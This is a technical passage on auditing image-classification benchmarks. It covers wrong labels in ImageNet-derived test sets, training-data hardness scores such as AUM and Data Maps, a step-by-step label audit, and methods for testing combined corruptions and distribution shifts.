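The same formula gives an estimate of how often individual classifiers repeat label mistakes. The most accurate of the 66 scores 88.4%, so it misses 11.6% of the images, and 42% of those have wrong labels. This gives c ≈ 44%, so the classifier predicted the recorded label on the other 56% of the wrongly labelled images. About 6 of its 88.4 points come from these matches, and its accuracy on correctly labelled images is about 92%. In some of the matches, the original label may be right and ReImageNet wrong. Others may be mistakes the classifier learned, because supervised models are trained on ImageNet's own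 training labels, which probably contain similar errors. Learned mistakes would also explain why Volkov and colleagues found that ReImageNet's labels raise the accuracy of supervised models by at most 1.2% and that of multimodal language models by 5% to 6%.

As a classifier improves, wrong labels make up a larger share of its failures. Suppose the fruit scale's test set has 1,000 pictures, 50 of them wrongly labelled, and a classifier's answers match 10 of the wrong labels. The other 40 count as failures. If the classifier also misses 10% of the 950 correctly labelled pictures, it has 95 failures on hard pictures, and wrong labels account for about 30% of the total. If a better classifier misses only 1% of the 950 and still fails on 40 wrong labels, they account for about 80%. In Guo's results, the share of wrong labels among a classifier's errors rises from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the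 most accurate model.

### Predicting the share of wrong labels

How many images a screen keeps turns out to matter more than how it selects them. Guo fitted the curve

θ = π · e^a · f^(β − 1),

with separate values of a and β for each way of tightening a screen. For screens that require more models to fail, a = 0.389 and β = 0.581, so each halving of f multiplies θ by 2^(1 − β), or 1.34. For screens that give one model more crops, the factor is 1.49.

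One test of the curve applies the selection rule behind ImageNet-D, a collection of generated pictures that four models all get wrong, to ImageNet's validation images. The rule keeps 10.8% of them. The curve predicts that 41.5% of the images it keeps have wrong labels, and the measured share is 41.4%. Across 394 screens made from the 36 classifiers not used to fit the curve, the average error is 2.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the curve applies to new models, but those tests used the same images as the fit.

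The curve does worse on other images and under some other rules:

| Screen | Predicted wrong labels (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 possible answers | 60.4 | 24.1 |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 fails | 27 | 27 |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 33 | 43 |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 46 | 67 |

Under ImageNet-A's rule, the classifier chooses among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This removes many chances for confusion, so the classifier gets fewer images wrong, but the removed confusions are about as common among correctly labelled images as among wrongly labelled ones. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the rule keeps 6.9% of the images instead of 2.3%, and the share of wrong labels is 28%, almost the same as with 200. The curve predicts far too many wrong labels because it is based on the assumption that a smaller f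 means a stricter screen.

On CIFAR-10, the curve's average error is 10.1 points, mostly because it predicts too few wrong labels. The best classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled picture, so wrong labels make up a large share of their few failures. After one strict screen, 7 of the 13 remaining pictures had wrong labels, compared with 0.8% of the whole test set. The relation between f and θ evidently depends on how hard the correctly labelled images are, so an evaluator with a new test set should measure θ on a sample instead of relying on the curve.

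The 61% may be inaccurate because ReImageNet's annotators saw model predictions while they worked, and an object that no model predicts is easier to overlook. Models rarely predict the labelled class for images that 66 classifiers misclassify, so the annotators may have missed it in some of them. ReaL has a similar weakness because its candidate classes came from model predictions. Having annotators label the images without seeing predictions could show how large the effect is. Guo also did not release the code and data with the paper, so others cannot yet repeat the analysis.

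### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

The released test sets need separate audits, because their images differ from those in the validation set and people removed some bad ones before release. ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images from several collections. Its designers included an image only if CLIP misclassified all 324 zoomed crops of it, then removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

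About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched 5,646 of these images to their originals by comparing thumbnails, and ReImageNet had labels for 5,464 of them. For 32% of those 5,464 images, ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers included no correct label. For the images from other collections, one volunteer checked 200 labels without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer couldn't decide on 57 and judged 41% of the other 143 to be wrong.

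That figure may be too low, because the volunteer accepted 4 of 14 control images whose labels were known to be wrong. If someone misses a share m of the wrong labels and never rejects a right one, the corrected rate is the observed rate divided by 1 − m. Here that gives 0.41 / (1 − 4/14), or 57%, but with only 14 control images the 95% interval runs from 40% to 90%. The rate was highest for ObjectNet pictures, at 66%. ObjectNet's labels come from how its photographs were taken, so the volunteer may have rejected some correct labels because the object was unrecognisable. Across all of ImageNet-Hard, the estimated share of wrong labels is about 36% without the correction and 44% with it.

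The same volunteer rejected a much smaller share of ImageNet-A's labels, 14 of the 140 they could decide on (10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%). ImageNet's validation set has 11.1% wrong labels overall and 6.5% in ImageNet-A's 200 classes, so there is no clear sign that the screen collected wrong labels. However, the volunteer found another 60 labels unclear, so the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. After the screen, people selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed many wrong labels.

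Automatic checking was much less reliable. Guo had two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that were hard for classifiers, the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong. On ImageNet-A, they caught only 1 of the 14 labels that the volunteer had judged wrong. Relying on them would have put ImageNet-A's error rate at 4%. An automatic judge that works well on one test set may therefore fail on another, so it needs to be checked against people on the same kind of images.

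### Accuracy and rankings after correction

Correcting wrong labels can raise a classifier's score a lot or hardly at all, depending on the scoring rule. If a picture of a pear is wrongly labelled "apple", either answer counts as right under lenient scoring, but only "pear" does under strict scoring. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, correcting the labels raises the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5% under lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, on the 4,767 images that show at least one ImageNet class, accuracy rises only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% interval for the gain includes zero.

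The difference arises because strict scoring also takes away undeserved points. It marks 26% of the classifier's original errors as correct, but it marks 13% of the original successes as wrong because the classifier named something that isn't in the picture. Lenient scoring can only add points. Correcting labels only for the images a model got wrong creates the same bias, so an evaluator should also correct labels for the images the model got right.

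Wrong labels mostly lower all models' scores by similar amounts, so the rankings change little. Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair, and is 1 if every pair is in the same order. Under strict scoring, it is 0.93 across the 103 models, so only about 3 or 4 pairs in 100 swap places. None of the top ten models moves by more than two places.

The effect is larger if the evaluator also removes pictures with several objects. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers miss and kept the 444 that both relabelings confirm as showing only the labelled class. The 36 classifiers that had no part in the selection average 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 confirmed ones. They average 79% on all validation images, so the confirmed images are still hard. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.85, and one model moves by eight places, though with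 only 444 images some of that movement must be chance.

Conclusions about robustness can also depend on the labels. Across all of ImageNet-Hard, the 22 image-text models have an average effective robustness of −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected ones. On the half with human corrections, it rises from −12.5 to −8.4 but stays negative. The change of sign therefore depends on corrections from the two automatic judges, which chose among classes that came partly from an image-text model, so it doesn't show that these models are robust on ImageNet-Hard.

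### Hardness scores for training images

Training data usually have no second set of labels, and there may be too many images for people to check. A hardness score is a number that ranks each training image by how hard it was to learn. Most hardness scores use the network's behaviour during training, because networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

The area under the margin (AUM), from Pleiss and colleagues in 2020, compares the recorded label with its strongest rival. At epoch t, let z_y be the logit of the recorded label y and z_i the logit of another class i. The margin for image x is

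M_t(x, y) = z_y(x) − max_{i ≠ y} z_i(x),

and the AUM is its average over all T epochs:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ_t M_t(x, y).

A low AUM means the network scored another class higher than the labelled one for much of training. Here are three invented training pictures, all labelled "apple", with their margins over four epochs.

| Picture | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
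| A clear apple | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| A pear | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| An oddly lit apple | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |

By epoch 4, the network has memorised the pear's wrong label, so its final answer would not point to the error. The average still does, because it includes the earlier epochs. But the oddly lit apple, which is correctly labelled, has the same AUM.

Data Maps, from Swayamdipta and colleagues in the same year, gives each image two numbers. If p_t is the probability of the recorded label at epoch t, they are

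confidence: μ = (1/T) · Σ_t p_t

variability: v = (1/T) · Σ_t (p_t − μ)².

An image is easy if its confidence is high and its variability is low, hard if both are low, and ambiguous if its variability is high. For example, probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% give a confidence of 15% and a variability of 0.0025, so the image is hard. Probabilities of 20%, 80%, 30% and 70% give a confidence of 50% and a variability of 0.065, so the image is ambiguous.

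### H-CAT's comparison of 13 scores

Seedat and colleagues used H-CAT to test how well 13 scores find planted hard images. They report over 14,000 setups, counting each combination of score, hardness type, share of hard images, dataset, network and random seed separately. One training run can supply all 13 scores, so they probably trained closer to 1,100 networks.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged images that are hard, and recall is the share of hard images that the score flags. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect score has an AUPRC of 1, and a random score has an AUPRC equal to the share of images that are hard. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore strong if 10% of the images are hard, but barely better than guessing if 50% are.

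Uniformly random wrong labels and unrelated images from another dataset were the easiest to find. Plausible confusions, such as an automobile labelled "truck", and atypical views were much harder. This makes sense because an automobile labelled "frog" conflicts with what the network learns about frogs, while one labelled "truck" fits fairly well with what it learns about trucks. Scores that do well on the usual test, random label errors, may therefore do much worse on the errors people make.

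The scores also became much less accurate as the share of hard images rose towards 50%, and Seedat and colleagues recommend using them only when that share is low. At high shares, there is no longer a large majority of easy images for the hard ones to stand out from. The fall in AUPRC understates the loss of useful information, because the AUPRC of a random score rises with the share of hard images.

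The table gives mean ranks by AUPRC from Seedat and colleagues' appendix, where 1 is best. The first test plants labels from a neighbouring class, the second changes the texture of the images, and the third plants images with both a changed texture and a plausible wrong label.

| Score | What it measures | Neighbouring label | Changed texture | Texture and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-IQ | Confidence, and the average of p(1 − p) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
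| AUM | Margin over the strongest rival class | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Data Maps | Confidence and variability | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Cleanlab | Estimated confusions between recorded and true labels | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| VoG | Variance of gradients during training | 5.2 | 13 | 13 |
| Prototypicality | Distance from the average features of the class | 5.6 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Agreement | Average top probability over repeated predictions | 7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
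| ALLSH | Change in the prediction when the image is altered | 8.4 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Forgetting | How often a right answer later turns wrong | 8.6 | 9 | 9.4 |
| Noise detector | Verdict of a second model on the training record | 10 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| GraNd | Size of the gradient | 11 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Loss | Average loss | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| EL2N | Distance between the predicted probabilities and the label | 13 | 12 | 12 |

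Data-IQ, AUM and Data Maps did best overall, and Seedat and colleagues recommend them when the type of hardness is unknown. Differences between scores of the same kind were not statistically significant, so the choice between Data-IQ and Data Maps, for example, matters little. All three also ranked the images similarly when the researchers retrained the network with another seed, but several other scores did not. The main findings held on chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked.

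The low ranks of loss and EL2N call for some caution. The loss for one image at one epoch is −ln p, where p is the classifier's confidence in the image's given label, so loss and confidence rank images in exactly the same order. Averages over several epochs should give similar orders. Yet confidence-based scores rank near the top and loss near the bottom. On MNIST with LeNet and neighbouring labels, loss ranked last of 13 by AUPRC but fourth by AUROC. Loss seems more likely to have ranked low because the software handled the scores differently than because of a real weakness, so an evaluator should test it on planted label errors before ruling it out.

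Seedat and colleagues also give inconsistent advice about distance-based scores. They describe Prototypicality as very strong on plausible label confusions, but recommend it mainly for changed images rather than wrong labels. In the table, it ranks lower on changed textures than on neighbouring labels.

### Combined hardness and severity

The last column of the table comes from a small experiment by Seedat and colleagues. They combined two types of hardness that often occur together in practice, since a blurred image is more likely to get a wrong label. They concluded that scores that do well on each type separately also do well on both together. Cleanlab, Data-IQ and AUM did so, and results were similar when they added noise instead of changing the texture. The ranks appear to average only two combinations of dataset and network, compared with four for the single types, so differences of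 one or two places mean little.

The experiment was also easier than the problem an evaluator usually faces. As Seedat and colleagues describe it, the planted images are both blurred and wrongly labelled, and the score only has to separate them from unaltered images. A real dataset would also contain blurred images with correct labels and clear images with wrong ones. To test whether a score can pick out the wrong labels, an evaluator would have to plant all four combinations of image clarity and label correctness and check how many blurred but correctly labelled images the score flags.

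In H-CAT's severity test, all the scores responded to stronger changes. Those based on gradients and loss changed by the largest percentages and those based on probabilities by the smallest, partly because the scores use different scales. For example, if the probability of the recorded label falls from 50% to 40%, confidence falls by 20% but the loss rises by 32%. A larger percentage change doesn't mean a score orders the images more accurately. The test also used only two severity levels for each type of change, which is too few to show whether a score rises steadily with severity.

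More fundamentally, a single score can't identify the type of hardness. The pear and the oddly lit apple have the same AUM, but the pear needs a new label and the apple should stay as it is. A cat in a set of fruit pictures may also have that score, and should be removed. Predictions from several networks can help distinguish these cases. If the networks confidently agree on "pear", a wrong label is more likely, and if they disagree, the picture itself may be unclear. Networks can also agree on the wrong class, as they did when they mistook viceroy butterflies for monarchs, so a person has to look at the picture before anyone changes its label.

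### An audit procedure

The following procedure estimates how much of a test set's apparent hardness comes from wrong labels, then uses hardness scores to check the training set.

1. Write down what counts as a correct label. The rule should cover pictures with several known objects, overlapping classes and pictures that show no class on the list.

2. Run several different classifiers and divide the test images into those that all of them miss and the rest. Draw a random sample from each group.

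3. Have at least two people judge the labels without seeing any model's answers. Mix in control pictures with known right and wrong labels to measure how many errors each person misses, and let people answer "unclear".

4. Estimate the number of wrong labels in each group and add them up. Suppose 400 of 10,000 test pictures defeat every classifier and 55 of 100 sampled ones have wrong labels, which suggests about 220 in that group. If 6 of 300 sampled from the other 9,600 are wrong, that group has about 192 more, for a total of 412, or 4.1%. The second estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3% of the group, but leaving it out would miss nearly half of the errors.

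5. Correct the estimates for the errors that people missed, and report a range that counts the unclear labels first as all right and then as all wrong.

6. Score every classifier on the sampled images with the original labels and with strict corrected ones, weighting the two groups by their sizes. Report both accuracies, both rankings and the highest score that a perfect classifier could get under the original labels.

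7. If the aim is a hard test set, keep only images whose labels people have confirmed, and leave the classifiers that selected them out of the ranking. If the classes overlap with ImageNet's, first apply the selection rule to ImageNet's validation set with all 1,000 answers allowed, and use ReImageNet and ReaL to count the wrong labels it collects.

8. For the training set, plant a known number of plausible wrong labels in a copy, train a network on it and check how many of them AUM or average confidence places among the lowest-scoring images. If the score finds most of them, compute it on the original training set and have people inspect images from the lowest upwards.

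9. Sort the inspected images by cause. Correct wrong labels, keep rare but valid views, and remove pictures that show no class on the list. Continue until few of the newly inspected labels are wrong, then check a random sample of the remaining images to estimate how many errors the score missed.

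## Testing several image changes at once

A picture of an apple can be taken in dim evening light with steam on the lens. A classifier that handles either problem alone may still fail when both occur, and separate tests can't reveal this. The evaluator also has to test the combination and compare the result with the one expected from the separate tests.

### Four versions of each picture

The basic design, called a factorial design, uses four versions of every source image: unchanged, with the first change only, with the second change only, and with both. All four versions show the same objects, so differences in accuracy between them can't come from the choice of photographs.

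Each change must have the same strength in the combined version as it has alone, and random details such as the positions of snowflakes must stay the same. To compare one pair of changes with another, the evaluator also has to match the changes by difficulty. Human accuracy is a better measure of difficulty than severity level or image quality, as it is for single changes. Severity levels are a poor guide because the same level can be harder for one change than for another. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, but shot noise does so only from severity 4. Image quality and classifier accuracy are related but not interchangeable, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out.

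The order of the changes can also matter. Blurring a noisy picture smooths away much of the noise, but noise added after the blur stays sharp. A sensible order is the one in which the changes arise when a photo is taken and saved, with weather first, then the lens, the sensor and finally file compression. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) instead treated each order as a separate test. Its six changes (contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl) gave 30 ordered pairs, and a sample of longer chains brought the total to 160 combinations.

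File compression can add an unplanned change. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the published ImageNet-C, stored as JPEG files, is significantly harder than the same corruptions applied in memory. All versions need the same compression, as in a test of a single change.

People have to check pictures that combine several changes separately from those with only one. For example, the sliders of CNS-Bench could produce a cartoon apple in heavy snow, which may be unrecognisable even if people can recognise the apple when only the snow or the cartoon style is applied.

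Fifteen corruptions form 105 pairs, so the evaluator usually has to choose which to test. The first pairs to test are those that will occur together in use. For the rest, overlap can guide the choice. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping if robustness to one goes along with robustness to the other, which is estimated by training networks on each corruption and testing them on both. Combining two corruptions with a large overlap often just produces a stronger version of one change. For example, two independent layers of Gaussian noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, are equivalent to one layer with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

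*Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think* found that networks' robustness can be inconsistent across degrees of shift, so testing two changes at only one strength each isn't enough. Testing every combination of the two at three levels (none, mild and strong) takes nine versions of each image.

### Baselines for the combined accuracy

Suppose a classifier scores 92% on in-distribution (ID) images, 78% on images with snow, 64% on cartoons and 57% on snowy cartoons. The interaction between snow and cartoon style is the measured accuracy on snowy cartoons minus the accuracy predicted from the other scores, so its size and even its sign depend on how the evaluator makes that prediction. Here are three common baselines.

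| Baseline | Calculation | Predicted accuracy (%) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the drops | 92 − 14 − 28 | 50.0 | +7.0 |
| Multiply the retained shares | 92 × (78/92) × (64/92) | 54.3 | +2.7 |
| Let the harder change decide | The lower of 78 and 64 | 64.0 | −7.0 |

The same 57% accuracy is higher than the first two baselines predict but lower than the third predicts. Adding the drops on the logit scale, which researchers often use to fit accuracy on the line, predicts only 35.4%, which makes 57% look very good.

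The baselines in the table correspond to different assumptions about which pictures fail. The calculations here assume that a picture the classifier gets wrong when clear stays wrong, and that a combined picture fails whenever either change alone would make it fail. Out of every 100 pictures, the classifier gets 92 right when they are clear. Snow makes 14 of these fail, and cartoon style makes 28 fail. If these are all different pictures, 50 remain right when both changes are applied. If the two kinds of failure are independent among the 92, 54.3 remain right. If every picture that fails with snow also fails as a cartoon, 64 remain right.

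All versions come from the same photographs, so the evaluator can count how many the classifier gets right in every single-change version instead of guessing. Suppose the classifier is right on the clear, snowy and cartoon versions of 60% of the photographs. If its accuracy on snowy cartoons is 57%, combining the changes lowers accuracy by a net 3 points beyond the failures that the separate tests found. The figure is net because the classifier may fail on a few pictures under one change but succeed under both, as when blur removes noise. For published results that give only average accuracies, the evaluator can report the interaction under several baselines, and should always print the accuracies on all four versions so that readers can apply their own.

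An interaction is less certain than a single accuracy because it combines the sampling errors of all the accuracies used to calculate it. With a separate set of 2,000 photographs for each version, the 95% interval would be about 3.7 points either way for the additive interaction and 3.2 for the multiplicative one. The 7-point interaction in the table would then be hard to explain by chance, but the 2.7-point one could be due to chance. Using the same photographs for all versions usually narrows the interval. The evaluator can then compute the interval by resampling photographs, keeping all versions of each one together, as for an average over severities.

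### Combined shifts in the training data

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100,000 experiments on single and combined shifts. They kept the test images fixed and changed the training images, the reverse of the snow and cartoon design.

Their method needs datasets that list several attributes of each image. One attribute is the label, and the others create the shifts. In dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes, the label is the shape (square, ellipse or heart), and the other attributes are object colour, background colour and size. Each attribute can create three kinds of shift:

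- Spurious correlation: nearly all training squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue. Only 1% of the training pictures break the pattern.
- Low data drift: some values are rare in training, such as red objects.
- Unseen data shift: some values never occur in training, such as blue objects.

To combine two shifts, Jeon and colleagues apply them to different attributes. For example, in the training set, object colour is correlated with shape, and purple backgrounds are missing. The test set contains every combination of attributes equally often. They use this setup with five datasets.

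| Dataset | Label, with number of classes | Attributes that create shifts | Accuracy from guessing (%) | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape (3) | Object colour, background colour, size | 33.3 | 810 |
| Shapes3D | Shape (4) | Object colour, background colour, size | 25 | 1,280 |
| SmallNORB | Type of toy (5) | Camera direction, camera height, lighting | 20 | 3,125 |
| CelebA | Gender (2) | Hair colour, smile, hair style | 50 | 800 |
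| DeepFashion | Dress or not (2) | Pattern, sleeves, fabric | 50 | 80 |

Each dataset yields 33 training sets: nine with one shift, 18 with two and six with three. DeepFashion has only 80 test images, so an accuracy of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9.5 points either way. Jeon and colleagues also tested on iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 from WILDS, where several uncontrolled shifts occur together.

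The 26 methods consist of five network designs, four kinds of augmentation, three de-biasing methods, two worst-case methods, six methods for generalising to new domains and six vision-language models. De-biasing methods are meant to stop a network from using misleading correlations, and worst-case methods give neglected groups more weight. Four of the domain methods need only one training domain, and mostly create training images with a new appearance. The other two penalise features that vary across the training data. The vision-language models classified the images without further training.

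### Floor effects and the hardest shift

Jeon and colleagues conclude that combined shifts are usually harder than single ones, but that the hardest shift in a combination tends to determine the result. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by unseen values and then rare ones. Adding another shift to a spurious correlation caused almost no further loss, and the correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts together.

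These comparisons rely mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where the training sets for each type of shift are nearly equal in size. In the other datasets, the sizes differ, so a difference in results could come from the amount of data rather than the type of shift. In Shapes3D, for instance, the training set with a spurious correlation has 65 images and the one with rare values has 624.

Average accuracy can also fall as more shifts are combined, even if their effects don't compound. A spurious correlation is one of the three single shifts, but it appears in two of the three pairs and in the triple. Suppose accuracy is 50% with a spurious correlation, 70% with unseen values and 80% with rare ones, and every combination is exactly as hard as its hardest part. Average accuracy is then 66.7% for single shifts, 56.7% for pairs and 50% for the triple. To show compounding, an evaluator therefore has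 to compare each combination with the individual shifts in it.

A floor effect could explain why the spurious correlation dominates. Every colour occurs equally often with every shape in the dSprites test pictures, so a classifier that looks only at object colour gets one third of them right, which is no better than guessing. If the correlation alone pushes accuracy that low, a second shift can't lower it further, even if it would be harmful on its own. The correlation was strong, since only about two of CelebA's 227 training pictures broke the pattern. Jeon and colleagues also tuned the methods on held-out pictures with the same correlation, which rewards a network for using it.

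For networks trained from scratch, the floor is a plausible explanation. A plain ResNet-18 averaged 62.4% over all the shifts, so its accuracy could have been near chance whenever there was a spurious correlation. The explanation is less plausible after pretraining on ImageNet, which raised the average to 81.5%. Four of the seven types of shift, counting combinations, include a spurious correlation. If the average weights the seven types equally, the pretrained network must have averaged at least about 68% on those four, even if it scored 100% on the other three. Guessing would average 36% over the five datasets. If a spurious correlation also dominates in pretrained networks, the floor can't be the main reason.

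The correlation may really dominate, because a network that relies on object colour ignores the background and so is hardly affected by the lack of purple backgrounds in training. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator could weaken the correlation until accuracy with that shift alone is, say, 75%, then add the second shift. If accuracy still doesn't fall, the correlation does dominate.

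Chance level also affects the multiplicative baseline. If guessing gives accuracy c, the baseline can multiply the retained shares of accuracy above chance:

A_both = c + (A₁ − c)(A₂ − c) / (A₀ − c),

where A₀ is ID accuracy and A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies under each change alone. For the snow and cartoon example, this predicts 54.8% with ten classes and 59.3% with two. A measured accuracy of 57% is therefore slightly better than predicted in the first case and worse in the second.

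### Methods under one shift and under several

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, even if its designers had only one in mind. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the main groups of methods. The first two columns of figures cover the five datasets with controlled shifts, and the last two cover the three from WILDS.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, pretrained |
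|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| De-biasing | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Worst-case | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| New domains, from one training domain | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| New domains, penalty on varying features | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

Pretraining helped far more consistently than augmentation, raising the average of every group on both kinds of data. Without pretraining, all four augmentation methods did worse on the WILDS datasets than a plain ResNet-18, so the paper's claim that augmentation is the best approach overall on both kinds of data is only partly true.

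Augmentation also raised ResNet-18's accuracy when the training data had no shift. Part of its benefit is therefore a general improvement in accuracy, which is especially valuable with training sets of a few hundred pictures and would help under any shift or combination of shifts. Measuring effective robustness would show how much of the gain goes beyond this general improvement.

The vision-language models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but 32.2% on WILDS. They were not trained on the skewed training sets, so the controlled shifts could not affect them. Their scores also depended heavily on the wording of the question, with LLaVA-1.5 scoring from 49.0% to 86.4% on dSprites. The newest of these models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

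Results from WILDS show that a method that helps with one shift may not help with another. Koh and colleagues tested Group DRO, which trains a network to reduce its loss on the worst-off group. It raised accuracy on the worst group of online comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. The groups in that test changed in frequency, but none was new. On the four datasets that combined new domains with differences between groups, Group DRO never beat standard training, and on FMoW it scored 30.8% against 32.3%. The tasks differ as well as the shifts, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference is due to the shift.

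In a more direct test, Mason and colleagues trained networks on clean images and on each of their six changes separately, then tested them on the 160 combinations. The images were handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 pictures and faces. One method trained the network to produce the same features for an image whichever change was applied. It improved accuracy on the combinations only slightly, and the similarity of features under single changes didn't predict that accuracy.

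A modular network did better. It has a separate module for undoing each change, and applies the modules one after another. However, Mason and colleagues gave this network a list of the changes in each test picture, which the other networks didn't get. A camera in a shop wouldn't have that information unless another system detected the changes first.

In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) trained one image generator for each change and applied two of these generators in sequence to the training pictures. The table shows accuracy on test pictures with both changes.

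| Images | Changes | Standard training (%) | With generated changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | Higher brightness and higher contrast | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and lower contrast | 13.6 | 49.9 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and snow | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and fog | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet | Lower contrast and fog | 8.4 | 23.2 |

The gains are largest for the two ImageNet pairs with lower contrast, where standard training does worst. But the comparison has no matching results for each change alone, so it can't show an interaction. The generated images may have helped with one of the two changes, without any benefit specific to the combination.

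The same gap affects tests that combine natural shifts with adversarial attacks. *OODRobustBench* (2023) evaluated 706 models built to withstand such attacks. On images from a shifted distribution, the models' robustness fell by an average of 18% and 31% for two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, and by 24% on ImageNet. Accuracy without an attack usually falls under such shifts too, so these figures alone don't show that the attack and the shift make each other worse. Testing for that requires measuring accuracy with and without the attack on both the original and the shifted images.

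### Compounding in WILDS

Satellite images provide some of the best evidence that real shifts can compound. In FMoW, a classifier identifies land use in pictures taken after the training period. Koh and colleagues found that, with standard training, its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. They report that this difference between regions appeared only on the later pictures, not on pictures from the training period.

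PovertyMap shows a similar pattern. Models estimate household wealth from satellite images, so they are scored by correlation instead of accuracy. Koh and colleagues look at urban and rural areas separately and focus on the group with the lower correlation. The gap between the groups was wider in countries outside the training set. In the worse group, the correlation was 0.45 for these countries, compared with 0.60 when training included images from them.

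A second shift doesn't always make the first one worse, however. In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts star ratings from the text of product reviews and does much worse for some reviewers than for others. Koh and colleagues found similar differences between reviewers whether or not they were new to the model. Because the dataset contains text, this is only weak evidence about images.

For natural shifts, the evaluator has to compare four groups of pictures rather than four versions of one picture, because nobody can photograph an African village in 2010 under the conditions of 2017. If the later period lowers accuracy by 5 points in the Americas and 25 points in Africa, the additive interaction is −20 points. The groups may also differ in their mix of land uses or in image quality, so each group needs the same checks as a single change of domain.

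### Full-spectrum tests

Full-spectrum tests mix shifted images of known classes with images of new classes to measure how well a classifier recognizes the former and rejects the latter. For example, a shop scale trained on apples but not mangoes should identify an apple in a foggy image and reject a mango. In the ImageNet version that *COOkeD* uses, the known-class images are ordinary ImageNet photographs plus ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, and the new-class images are OpenOOD's usual near and far sets.

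Covariate shift makes detection harder because fog or a bruise can lower the classifier's top probability for an apple to the level of a mango's. To address this, COOkeD averages the class probabilities from three classifiers: a standard one, CLIP without further training, and one trained on CLIP's features. The three tend to fail in different settings, and the paper reports that the average is more robust than existing detectors.

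A pooled full-spectrum score depends on the share of known images that are shifted, just as a pooled score for near and far sets depends on the share of each. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95% for mangoes against clear known fruit and 65% against foggy known fruit. The pooled AUROC is 80% if half of the known fruit is foggy and 71% if four fifths of it is. The evaluator should therefore report each group separately.

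To compute FPR95, the evaluator must also choose which images to use to set the threshold. Using clear fruit alone fits a scale whose maker has only clear pictures. The detector will then accept 95% of the clear fruit but may reject a large share of the foggy fruit, and the report must include that share. If the maker can collect foggy pictures, the evaluator can set the threshold on an equal mixture of clear and foggy fruit. The detector can then reject at most 10% of the foggy fruit, but it may accept many more mangoes.

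Spratling objects that detection scores ignore the labels of accepted images. This matters especially here because fog also causes wrong labels. If the scale accepts 90% of foggy fruit pictures and labels 70% of those correctly, it accepts and correctly labels only 63% of all the foggy pictures.

The usual full-spectrum test includes clear and shifted images of known classes, but it leaves out one of the four combinations, new classes with those same shifts. In the shop, steam would blur the mangoes as much as the apples. A detector that scores every foggy picture as unusual would look bad on a test of foggy apples against clear mangoes, and excellent on clear apples against foggy mangoes. The IS-OOD grid varies the appearance of new-class images, but a test for the steamy shop needs to compare apples and mangoes under the same fog.

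## Noisy training labels combined with shifted test images

Wrong training labels and changed test images can also occur together. For example, a company may train a fruit-recognizing scale on labels that busy shop staff typed in, then sell it to shops with different lighting. If the wrong labels lower accuracy by only 2 points on ordinary pictures, the company may conclude that they did little harm, but they could lower accuracy much more in the other shops.

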